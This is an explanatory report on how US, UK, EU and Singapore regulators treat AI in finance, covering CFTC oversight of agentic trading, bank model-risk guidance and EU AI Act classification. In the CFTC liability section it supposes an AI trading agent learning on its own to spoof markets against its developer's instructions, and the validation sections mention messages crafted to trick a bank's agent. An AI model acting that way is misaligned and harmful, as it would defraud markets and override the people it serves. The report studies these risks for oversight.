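No CFTC rule requires a firm to report that it uses AI. The closest requirement is that exchanges, clearing houses and swap data repositories must notify CFTC staff before they make material changes to their automated systems. An exchange that replaced its surveillance software with a machine-learning system would probably have to give notice, because the change could affect reliability. The requirement doesn't cover trading firms, so a firm could hand all its orders to an AI agent without giving notice.

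The agency knows much more about who is trading. Exchanges send it transaction data and related order information every day. Brokers and clearing firms file ownership and control reports, which identify who owns and who controls accounts that hold large positions or trade at least 50 contracts of one product on one exchange in a day. Staff letters have relaxed parts of this reporting. Exchanges collect further details under their own rules. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, requires traders to mark each order as manual or automated and to attach an ID for the person or team responsible.

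An investigator can use this data to trace a suspicious order to an account and then to a name. The "automated" mark applies to both a fixed-rule program from 2005 and an agent built on the latest language model, so the CFTC cannot use it to count the orders that come from AI. The CFTC also cannot use the data to identify accounts whose agents run on the same model.

AI agents may also undermine an assumption behind the reports on high-volume accounts. CFTC rules define the controller of such an account as a natural person who actually directs its trading. This definition works for someone who runs a fixed-rule program. But if a customer tells an agent to hedge a farm's wheat crop and the agent picks every trade, the customer directs the trading only loosely, and no other person directs it.

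### A new chairman and a new vocabulary

Michael Selig became chairman in December 2025. A month later he ordered a "Future-Proof" review of the agency's rules, which he argued had not kept up with the markets, according to FIA's *CFTC Chair pushes to 'future-proof' derivatives oversight* (2026). *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) lists principles-based regulation among the priorities in Selig's speech of 9 March. Giancarlo, now a lawyer in private practice, is the commissioner who had opposed Regulation AT. In the same speech, Selig spoke of AI systems that execute orders "at speeds and volumes far beyond human capacity", according to The Block's *'America is now the crypto capital of the world,' CFTC's Selig says*. The agency set up an Innovation Task Force that month to work on AI and autonomous systems,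 crypto assets and prediction markets.

Congress designed the CFTC to have five commissioners, but in June 2026 Selig, its chairman, controlled it alone. Lothian (2026), in *The CFTM's One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*, criticised this arrangement as an invitation to lobbying and legal challenges. A lone chairman can propose a rule on agents without persuading any colleague, though a successor could undo it just as easily.

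In May, Selig indicated that the CFTC might write new rules for AI as firms begin to use it in riskier areas such as trading and financial advice. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the agency was already meeting firms that wanted to build AI models into advisory software and exchange functions. Selig expected many new tools that let people develop trading strategies and get advice through a chat window. Despite the article's headline, he made no firm commitment to new rules.

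The agency's Innovation Advisory Committee met for the first time on 20 August. Part of its AI discussion was about futures on computing capacity, which several members wanted so that companies building data centres could hedge their costs. The CFTC had asked for public comment on such contracts the day before. Members also urged the agency to regulate conduct in AI trading rather than particular models or tools. One of them cited Regulation AT and its source-code provisions as a mistake to avoid, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting*. This member wanted the CFTC to ensure that a responsible person or company can be identified for every order, whether it comes from an AI model or an older algorithm. The participants came from crypto firms, traditional finance and technology companies, so their agreement is better evidence of what the industry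 wants than of what would protect the public.

On 21 September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables called the Frontier Forum, starting with one on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance". The agenda, published on 20 October, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (Newsroom America, *CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to use that name for all AI without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The CFTC's term therefore covers even ordinary machine-learning models, not just software that is cleverer than people.

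### Developer registration, liability and "know your agent"

The forum took place on 28 October. Its second session was about agents that carry out transactions for market participants, and panellists were to discuss whether and how the CFTC's rules apply to those transactions. The agenda proposed no rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Most of the speakers listed in EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) came from companies and industry groups.

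Selig's keynote speech discussed the legal problems in more detail, using the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards by staking Ether (locking up some of this crypto asset to help run its network) and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports three questions the example raises: whether the developer has to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how regulators can identify the customer behind its trades. In Selig's view, the current rules assume that regulators can identify each market participant and its role. An agent that holds assets and trades for someone else does not fit neatly into any of those roles.

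The law at least offers a starting point for deciding whether developers must register. A person who is paid to advise others on futures trading is generally a commodity trading advisor and must register. CFTC rules exempt advisers who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to a client's circumstances, so a company that sells the same trading signals to every subscriber can often avoid registration. An agent that looks at a customer's positions and then trades for that customer both tailors its advice and directs the account, which puts it outside the exemption. The company offering the agent is the obvious candidate for registration, but it may have built the agent on a model from another company that has no dealings with the customer or with futures trading. Requiring every supplier of a general-purpose model to register would be excessive.

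Liability is harder because the main offences depend on a state of mind. To prove spoofing, for example, the CFTC must show that someone placed an order intending to cancel it before execution. But an AI agent might discover on its own that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour, without the customer's knowledge and even though the developer told it to obey the law. US commodities law makes a principal liable for an agent acting within the scope of its job, but Congress wrote that provision with human and corporate agents in mind. Registered firms have a separate duty to supervise the accounts they handle, which the CFTC can enforce without proving that anyone intended harm. That duty is probably the CFTC's most practical tool against a broker that lets agents trade unchecked, but it does not bind an ordinary customer who owns an agent.

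Selig's question about identification leads to an idea called "know your agent". "Know your customer" rules require a broker to verify its customers' identities, and know-your-agent checks would extend this to software. An agent might present a digital credential showing which customer it acts for, who built it and how much it may trade, and the broker would check this before accepting an order. An investigator could then see at once that customer A's agent sent the order, that company B built the agent, and that the trade was larger than customer A had authorised.

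Such a scheme would work best where a broker or exchange controls access. On a decentralised crypto exchange, an agent can trade from an anonymous wallet, and nobody checks its credentials. Developers also update agents often, so an agent's software might change completely within months of the credential being issued. The scheme would have to record the current version of the underlying model to be of much use after an accident.

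Selig also said that agents could give small traders and businesses the kind of risk-management tools that only large institutions have had. But Selig warned that agents might make unexpected choices as markets shift, that their speed could make surveillance harder, and that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades.

The warning about correlated trading concerns a different problem from the three questions. If thousands of similar agents sell on the same news, the price can collapse even if every agent has a registered developer, a known owner and a valid credential. Know-your-agent data could help the CFTC see the danger in advance if it included the model behind each agent, because staff could then add up the positions that depended on each model. They would still need a way to act on that information, such as asking exchanges to tighten their limits.

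Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Earlier that month, he said the CFTC was also building its own AI to police markets.

News coverage since then shows no CFTC proposal specific to AI. On 3 December the agency proposed new protections for retail customers, titled "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification", which Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) describes as a response to the growing number of such customers. AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026) reports that the proposal covers marketing, incentive schemes and the safeguarding of clearing members' property, and would require clearing houses to accept some participants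 directly. Direct access could matter a good deal for AI agents because, without a broker, the exchange or clearing house would have to find out whose agent was trading and would lose the broker's separate check on the agent's orders.

### The case for technology-agnostic rules

At the August committee meeting, Tom Sexton made the clearest argument against special rules for AI. Sexton runs the National Futures Association (NFA), the US derivatives industry's self-regulatory body, which oversees many of the firms that would have to follow any new rule. He argued that the CFTC should focus on identification and attribution, and should treat orders from a spreadsheet macro and an advanced AI model the same way. *CFTC's New AI Playbook* (Lothian, 2026) reports that Sexton also warned against "precautionary" bans, and that other participants feared AI-specific rules would drive innovation offshore.

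Sexton is right that an oversized order does the same damage whatever produced it. A rule for AI alone would also need a definition of AI, and firms would pay lawyers to keep them outside it. Many trading systems mix fixed rules with machine learning, so a firm could face different duties for two parts of the same order. A regulator that writes rules around today's language models may also have to rewrite those rules in two years.

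AI agents make it harder to attribute an order to the person responsible. When a spreadsheet macro sends a bad order, the person who wrote or ran the macro can usually explain it. An agent's order may result from a customer's vague instruction, an app developer's settings, a model company's training and a misleading news article, and each party can plausibly blame another. The problem is smaller on a futures exchange, where every order can already be traced to an account with an owner. Regulators can therefore find someone to question, but they may still lack a way to decide who was at fault. In decentralised crypto markets, they may not be able to find the owner at all.

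Attribution also helps mainly after the damage is done. Good records would help the CFTC punish a careless firm, and the threat of punishment makes firms more careful, but a small company with little capital may risk far more of other people's money than it could repay. That is a reason to require tests and limits in advance, and such rules can be technology-neutral too. The EU's testing rules apply to both fixed-rule algorithms and neural networks, as Regulation AT would have done. The CFTC could therefore accept Sexton's principle in full and still require firms to test whatever software sends their orders.

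## Model risk: what banks must show about the models they use

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to test models before using them, a step the CFTC leaves to trading firms. Their concern is model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. For 15 years the same guidance covered nearly every model that mattered to a bank, from loan scoring to derivatives pricing. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter, looser text that excludes generative AI and AI agents.

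### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A method that takes expert opinions as inputs also counts if its output is quantitative.

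A scorecard or neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default is therefore a model. A language model that drafts letters is harder to classify, because a letter is not an estimate. The agencies excluded such qualitative tools from the guidance but still expected banks to control them rigorously.

SR 11-7 required sound model development, independent validation and governance. Developers had to state what a model was for, justify its theory and data, test it under extreme conditions and document all of this. People who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval then had to validate it, and the bank had to review it at least once a year. Directors and senior managers had to set policies for all this work. The bank also had to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired.

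The Federal Reserve and OCC called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people criticise a model and can get it changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks the competence if they cannot follow the mathematics. A junior analyst lacks the influence if the head of lending can ignore their report. The agencies also warned against relying on complaints from a model's users, who seldom object to errors in their own favour. For example, a sales team paid by volume will rarely complain that a model approves too many loans.

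### What changed in April 2026

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC and the FDIC issued the same guidance. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The new text, which the Federal Reserve publishes as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old outline but relaxes most of the details:

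| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that fits the definition | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them fall outside |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
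| Who validates | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Inventory | An expectation | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so it applies to one that sets credit card limits but not to an agent that can change those limits. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for the agent from its own risk management practices.

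Many systems combine a language model with a conventional model. If a language model reads payslips and passes the income figures to a scorecard, the guidance covers only the scorecard. A validator can still check the income figures, because assessing a model's inputs is part of validating it.

The agencies also said that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a limited change, since all three had adopted rules in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. But an examiner who finds an untested model must now argue that the practice is unsafe, rather than simply point to a missed annual review.

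There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because several of the old tests don't work on agents, as the example below shows, and a bank that had to pass them all might never deploy even a harmless one. But it leaves banks with the least guidance on the software most able to act by itself. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note, the OCC predicted in its spring risk report that banks might use more generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions", and warned that methods of validating it were still evolving. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about this "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

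The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the administration's term for all AI, but the OCC (2026) designed the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems. Examiners are to judge a system by what could go wrong and how freely it acts, not by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is a better test than the one in April's footnote, which depends on the type of technology.

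However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It also guides only the OCC's own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion threshold. In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

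### Validating a credit-loss regression

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of credit card loans and forecasts its yearly losses with a simple regression:

loss rate (%) = 0.5 + 0.6 × unemployment rate (%)

The model forecasts losses of 2.9 per cent, or $290 million, if unemployment is 4 per cent, and $650 million if it is 10 per cent.

The validator first examines the model's design. Linking losses to unemployment makes sense because people who lose their jobs miss payments. But if unemployment never passed 7 per cent in the data used to build the model, the $650 million forecast extrapolates beyond that data, and a straight line may understate losses in a deep recession. The validator also checks whether past borrowers resemble current ones, since the bank may have begun lending to people with weaker credit.

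The validator next tests how the forecast responds to changes in the inputs. Raising unemployment by 0.1 percentage points should add $6 million to forecast losses, so if it adds $60 million, someone has made a mistake in the code. The validator also confirms that the unemployment figures are accurate, that only approved staff can alter the code and that the system logs every change. Finally, the validator compares the forecast with one from a vendor's model. If the vendor's model forecasts losses of 3.3 per cent and the bank's forecasts 2.9 per cent, the bank has to find out why, though the vendor's model may be the one that is wrong.

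Finally, the validator back-tests the model by comparing its forecasts with actual losses in a period the developers did not use to build it. Suppose the model forecast losses of 2.9 per cent for 2025, with a likely range of 2.5 to 3.3, and actual losses were 3.8. The model may omit an important factor, such as looser lending standards, or the bank may have had bad luck. Several misses in the same direction would justify rebuilding the model. Until then, the bank could add a safety margin to every forecast.

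### Validating an agent built on a supplier's model

Suppose the bank builds an agent on a supplier's language model to deal with cardholders who are behind on their payments. The agent reads the customer's file, exchanges messages with the customer, offers a repayment plan and changes the payment schedule. The 2026 guidance does not cover this agent, but the bank's validators might still start with the steps they know.

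Banks have trouble assessing the design of a large language model because the supplier keeps its training data secret. They cannot check whether the model learned from people like their customers, or whether it had already seen the public test questions on which the supplier reports high scores. For ordinary supplier models, the Federal Reserve accepts that banks may not receive the underlying data, but still considers it sound practice to understand what data went into development. With a large language model, a bank can do little more than read the supplier's summary. It can, however, score the agent on test cases built from the bank's own past files, which the supplier has never seen.

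Sensitivity testing only partly works here. The validator can word the same request in 50 different ways and check that the agent offers the same plan each time. But customers can write anything, so their messages are harder to cover with tests than an unemployment rate, which stays within a fairly narrow range. Some customers may write messages designed to trick the agent into a better offer.

Change control fails if the supplier updates the model without notice. The bank would have no record of the change, and its customers would be dealing with a model the validator never approved. The bank can negotiate for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and it can rerun a standard set of test cases every night to catch unannounced ones. A fixed version only postpones the next validation, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

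Back-testing is harder still for open-ended outputs such as repayment offers, because they are not forecasts that later turn out to be right or wrong. The bank can have staff grade a sample of conversations. A second language model could grade all of them much more cheaply, but it may miss the same kinds of errors that the first one makes. As with trading agents, clean tests cannot rule out rare mistakes. Even if 500 test conversations contained no serious errors, an agent that handles 20,000 conversations a month could still make 120 such errors in that time.

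The bank can still learn a lot from outcomes by assigning customers at random to the agent or to human staff, then comparing how many keep to their plans, complain or default. Such a trial would provide better evidence than banks have for many of their ordinary models. However, it takes months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the end.

Since tests reveal so little about rare errors, banks also limit what an agent can do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, released a toolkit in March 2026 with case studies from financial firms. Days later, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the local banking association published a handbook on guardrails, which are automatic checks on a language model's inputs and outputs. Banks can also use human review. The OCC's framework distinguishes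 a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in.

The bank might let its agent agree to small changes in the payment schedule, refer larger ones to a person, and bar the agent from writing off debt. These limits cap the damage from any one mistake, but they don't show that the agent does its job well. The agent could offer worse plans to customers who write poor English and still stay within the limits.

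### Britain, the euro area and Singapore

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which has applied since 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover model identification and ranking, governance, development, independent validation, and ways to reduce the remaining risk. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

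SS1/23 resembles SR 11-7, but its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so the repayment agent probably counts as a model in Britain. Under SS1/23, banks should also make sure that suppliers' models have been validated as strictly as their own, which is hard when a supplier will not disclose its training data. The statement applies only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so it leaves out many smaller lenders.

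The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its *Guide to internal models* in July 2025. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain such models adequately and to justify any extra complexity with better performance. The guide is not binding law, but banks need the ECB's permission to use an internal model for capital requirements or to change one materially. This strictness makes sense because a bank can hold less capital if it estimates its risks to be lower, which gives it a reason to prefer a model that understates them. The guide covers only these capital models, so it does not apply to the repayment agent. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for some credit models.

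Singapore's guidelines have the broadest scope. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). In the 2025 draft, MAS proposed controls on testing, monitoring, human oversight, explainability and changes to models, in proportion to the risk of each use (Rahmat Lim, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

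The MAS guidelines do not apply yet. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS originally proposed a 12-month transition for everything. It plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Banks that depart from MAS guidelines break no law, but MAS can consider the departure when it assesses their risk.

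### Aggregate model risk

In both versions of the US guidance, the agencies expected banks to consider their models together as well as one by one. Aggregate model risk arises when one model feeds another, when several models share data, assumptions or methods, or when one event could make many of them inaccurate at once.

Suppose the bank uses the same unemployment forecast in its models for credit cards, mortgages and business loans. If the forecast is 2 percentage points too low, the card model alone will underestimate losses by $120 million. The other two models will err in the same direction, so the bank can't count on the errors to cancel out. A good inventory shows which models depend on the same forecast, so the bank can see this danger in advance.

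This exercise covers the models that one bank uses, including those it buys. If ten banks rent the same loss model from one supplier, each should consider how heavily it depends on that model. But the guidance does not require a bank to find out who else uses the model, and the bank would struggle to do so because suppliers and rivals have little reason to tell it.

A bank could read the guidance more broadly. The Federal Reserve includes any factor that could harm several models at once, and a wave of selling by other banks with similar models would qualify. A careful bank might therefore test how its models would cope. That test would be for the bank's own protection, and the guidance would not require it to consider how much its own selling added to the wave. Supervisors are better placed to do that because examiners can ask many banks for their model inventories and count how many rely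 on the same model, but the 2026 guidance does not provide for such a count.

For AI agents, adding up risk is optional even within one bank, because the OCC says its November framework does not require it. The framework touches on other firms' systems in one place. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's plans for handling failures may cover outside agents that deal with the bank through its own channels. For example, a customer's personal agent might send the bank's repayment agent thousands of slightly different requests until it got the best possible plan. The bank would have good reason to prepare for this because it would bear the losses.

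## The EU AI Act: which financial uses are high-risk and what follows

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant mainly to protect the people AI systems affect, such as a borrower rejected by a scoring model, whereas bank supervisors' model risk guidance is meant mainly to protect banks from their own models. The Act binds firms directly in every member state and also covers foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A large firm that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

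The Act lists only two kinds of financial use as high-risk: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing or pricing their risk for life and health insurance. The duties for both will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than legislators first planned.

### Four levels of risk

The Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels:

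- Unacceptable risk: nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. A lender might breach the ban on social scoring if it marked people down for behaviour that has nothing to do with repaying loans.
- High risk: uses that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Firms may use these systems if they meet a long list of requirements.
- Limited risk: systems with transparency duties. For example, a bank's chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.
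- Minimal or no risk: everything else, with almost no new duties.

Requirements from two of the Act's risk levels can apply to the same system. For example, a chatbot that interviews loan applicants and then scores them must meet the high-risk requirements and also inform applicants that they are talking to an AI.

The Act sets separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most AI agents. It classifies the most capable of these as models with "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm from the model itself, not trouble spreading between banks.

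### The classification test

A firm must first decide whether its software is an AI system. The definition, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A neural network fits this definition, but a program that only follows rules written by people, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments this year", does not, because it infers nothing.

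Traditional credit scorecards are harder to classify. Many use logistic regression, a simple statistical method whose weights anyone can read. Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some uses of regression from the Act's definition of AI, but does not make clear whether credit scoring is one of them. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB proposed in March 2026 clarifying that such models should generally not count as high-risk, because they are transparent and banks have long used them. Legislators left the definition unchanged. *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds that the uncertainty forces banks to make conservative assumptions. The ECB is right that transparency matters, since a readable scorecard is easier to check for unfairness. But an unfair scorecard harms a borrower as much as an unfair neural network does, and the ECB's proposal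 could have removed a large share of consumer lending from the Act.

The next question is the system's intended purpose, which means the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if this purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The list is exhaustive, and two entries concern finance:

- Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.
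- Point 5(c) covers systems intended for risk assessment and pricing of natural persons in life and health insurance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and say that a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Under the draft, a credit bureau's scoring system falls under these entries even though another company makes the lending decision.

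A system also stays on the high-risk list when a person makes the final decision. A scoring model that only advises a loan officer is high-risk in the EU, while an agent that moves a customer's savings between accounts without asking is not. American bank examiners at the OCC, by contrast, look closely at how freely a system acts.

Point 5(b) does not cover a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud, even if its results later feed into a credit assessment. Life and health insurance have no such exception. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that systems for calculating the capital that banks and insurers must hold should not count as high-risk. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override them, so this statement gives less protection than the fraud exception in Annex III.

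Finally, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not materially influence decisions because it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scans into text;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects departures from past decision patterns, without replacing the human assessment; or
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

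The provider judges for itself whether a system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but legislators kept it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability. Credit scoring is profiling, so the exemption can't cover it, though it can cover software that only handles a borrower's paperwork.

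### Eight systems put through the test

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a consumer loan | Yes | Evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| Score for a loan to a small limited company | No | The borrower is not a natural person |
| Price for motor insurance | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health |
| Filter that spots forged payslips | No | Fraud exception |
| Trading algorithm | No | Trading is not a listed use |
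| Robo-adviser, which picks investments for a customer | No | Investment advice is not a listed use |
| Model that calculates a bank's capital requirement | No, if it has no other purpose | Recital 58 |
| Agent that gathers documents for a loan officer | No, if it evaluates nothing | Article 6(3) |

When the owner of a small company backs its loan, the European Commission's draft would keep an assessment of the owner outside point 5(b), because the company is the main beneficiary. One of the draft's examples also excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone, even though sole traders are natural persons. This second exclusion is hard to defend, because a sole trader is personally liable for the business's debts and bears all the harm from a wrong refusal.

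In insurance, whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on the product and the stage of the contract. The list covers private long-term care insurance and some personal pensions, but not motor insurance, even though a motor premium can decide whether someone can afford to drive to work. Claims handling is excluded even for health insurance, so a system that prices a health policy is high-risk, but one that decides whether the policy pays for an operation is not, though the second decision may matter far more to a sick customer.

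The Act treats loan pricing differently from insurance pricing. Point 5(b) does not cover a system that sets interest rates, even one that relies on a credit score, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness in the same process. A lender could therefore approve nearly everyone and use a separate pricing model to charge weak applicants 35 per cent interest. Many would decline the loan, which would have much the same effect as refusing them.

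The AI Act can also affect the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. EU banking law lets a bank use its own risk estimates for this calculation only if those estimates also play an essential part in how it approves credit and manages risk. This rule, known as the use test, prevents a bank from showing its supervisor a model that understates risk while using a different one for lending. But a model that a bank also uses to assess borrowers is high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission considers the systems separately, so if the capital model's output feeds a distinct credit-scoring system, only the scoring system is high-risk.

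This is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which treats several connected systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The Commission wrote that rule to stop firms from escaping the Act by splitting a system into parts, and explicitly applies it to AI agents. The Commission accepts that banks and supervisors will have to settle the boundary between capital and scoring systems case by case.

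The document-gathering agent is exempt if it only emails an applicant for payslips, converts them to text, sorts them into folders and notes any that are missing, because these tasks are procedural and preparatory. It loses the exemption if it adds that the applicant's income "looks unstable", because it is then evaluating a person's finances. Under the rule on connected systems, it also loses the exemption if it calls a scoring tool and passes the result to the loan officer, because the agent and the tool then serve a high-risk purpose together.

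The agent's status is less clear if it only copies the income figure into the bank's scoring system. Copying a number is a very narrow task, but a misread digit could lead the bank to reject the application. The draft exempts a preparatory function only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the case. A strict supervisor could use that wording to classify almost any document reader connected to a credit score as high-risk.

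The agent from the previous section, which negotiates repayment plans with cardholders who have fallen behind, is also a borderline case. If it estimates how much a customer can afford each month, it is assessing their ability to pay. But the Commission excludes systems that only monitor existing loans for a bank's internal risk management. This agent does more than monitor, so a careful bank would treat it as high-risk.

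### Why trading and portfolio management fall outside

Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list, however advanced the model they run on, because they predict prices or place orders and do not assess anyone's access to a service. Robo-advisers assess people's income, goals and tolerance for losses, but they do so to choose suitable investments, which the European Commission distinguishes from judging creditworthiness. The Commission also does not consider buying securities, or borrowing against them to trade, an essential service.

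There are good reasons for leaving trading out of Annex III. The annex addresses dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a bad trade usually costs the firm or its investors money. MiFID II already requires trading firms to test their algorithms, limit orders and keep a kill function. Applying the AI Act as well would make firms document each AI algorithm under two sets of definitions, while a fixed-rule algorithm that could do just as much damage would fall outside the Act.

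However, the MiFID II rules were not designed for AI, and ESMA's 2026 briefing is not binding. A market collapse also hurts people who never chose to trade, such as workers whose pension funds own shares. The treatment of retirement savings looks arbitrary too, because a system that prices a personal pension may be high-risk while a robo-adviser that invests the same person's life savings is not.

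The exclusion probably matters little for trading. The high-risk duties mainly concern how one system treats the people it affects, and checking a model's training data for bias would not have stopped the 2010 flash crash. The case against the exclusion is stronger for robo-advice, because a customer may rely on one system for the largest financial decision of their life. Duties to keep logs, test accuracy and provide human oversight would fit that situation well.

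The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight areas already listed, and only if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that posed by existing entries. Robo-advice might just fit under essential private services. Adding trading would almost certainly require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Neither change looks likely soon. A European Parliament resolution on AI in finance noted the two listed uses. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the resolution, adopted on 25 November 2025, stressed avoiding unnecessary regulatory burdens.

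### What high-risk status requires

Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here is what they might mean for a consumer credit model:

| Article | Provider's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Measure how often the model rejects people who would have repaid |
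| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | Check whether the data include enough recent immigrants with short credit histories |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before launch | Describe the model's design, data and test results |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Record the model version and output for each application |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | Warn lenders that the model is less accurate for self-employed people |
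| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let a loan officer understand, override or stop the model |
| 15 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test what happens when an applicant's data are incomplete |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Set written procedures for testing, changes and incidents |
| 43 | Assess conformity before launch | Check the system against all the requirements above |

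For credit and insurance systems, the provider carries out the Article 43 assessment itself, without an outside inspector, then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. A supervisor can demand the documents later. Supervisors examine the models that set a bank's capital more closely beforehand than those that decide who gets a mortgage, because banks need permission before using capital models.

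A deployer, the party that uses a system professionally, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Data protection and consumer credit law give borrowers further rights.

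Article 27 requires deployers of the listed credit and insurance systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which most private companies that use high-risk systems do not need. Before first using a credit model, a bank must describe where the model fits into its lending, how long and how often it will use the model, which groups the model may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the model and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the authority that enforces the Act.

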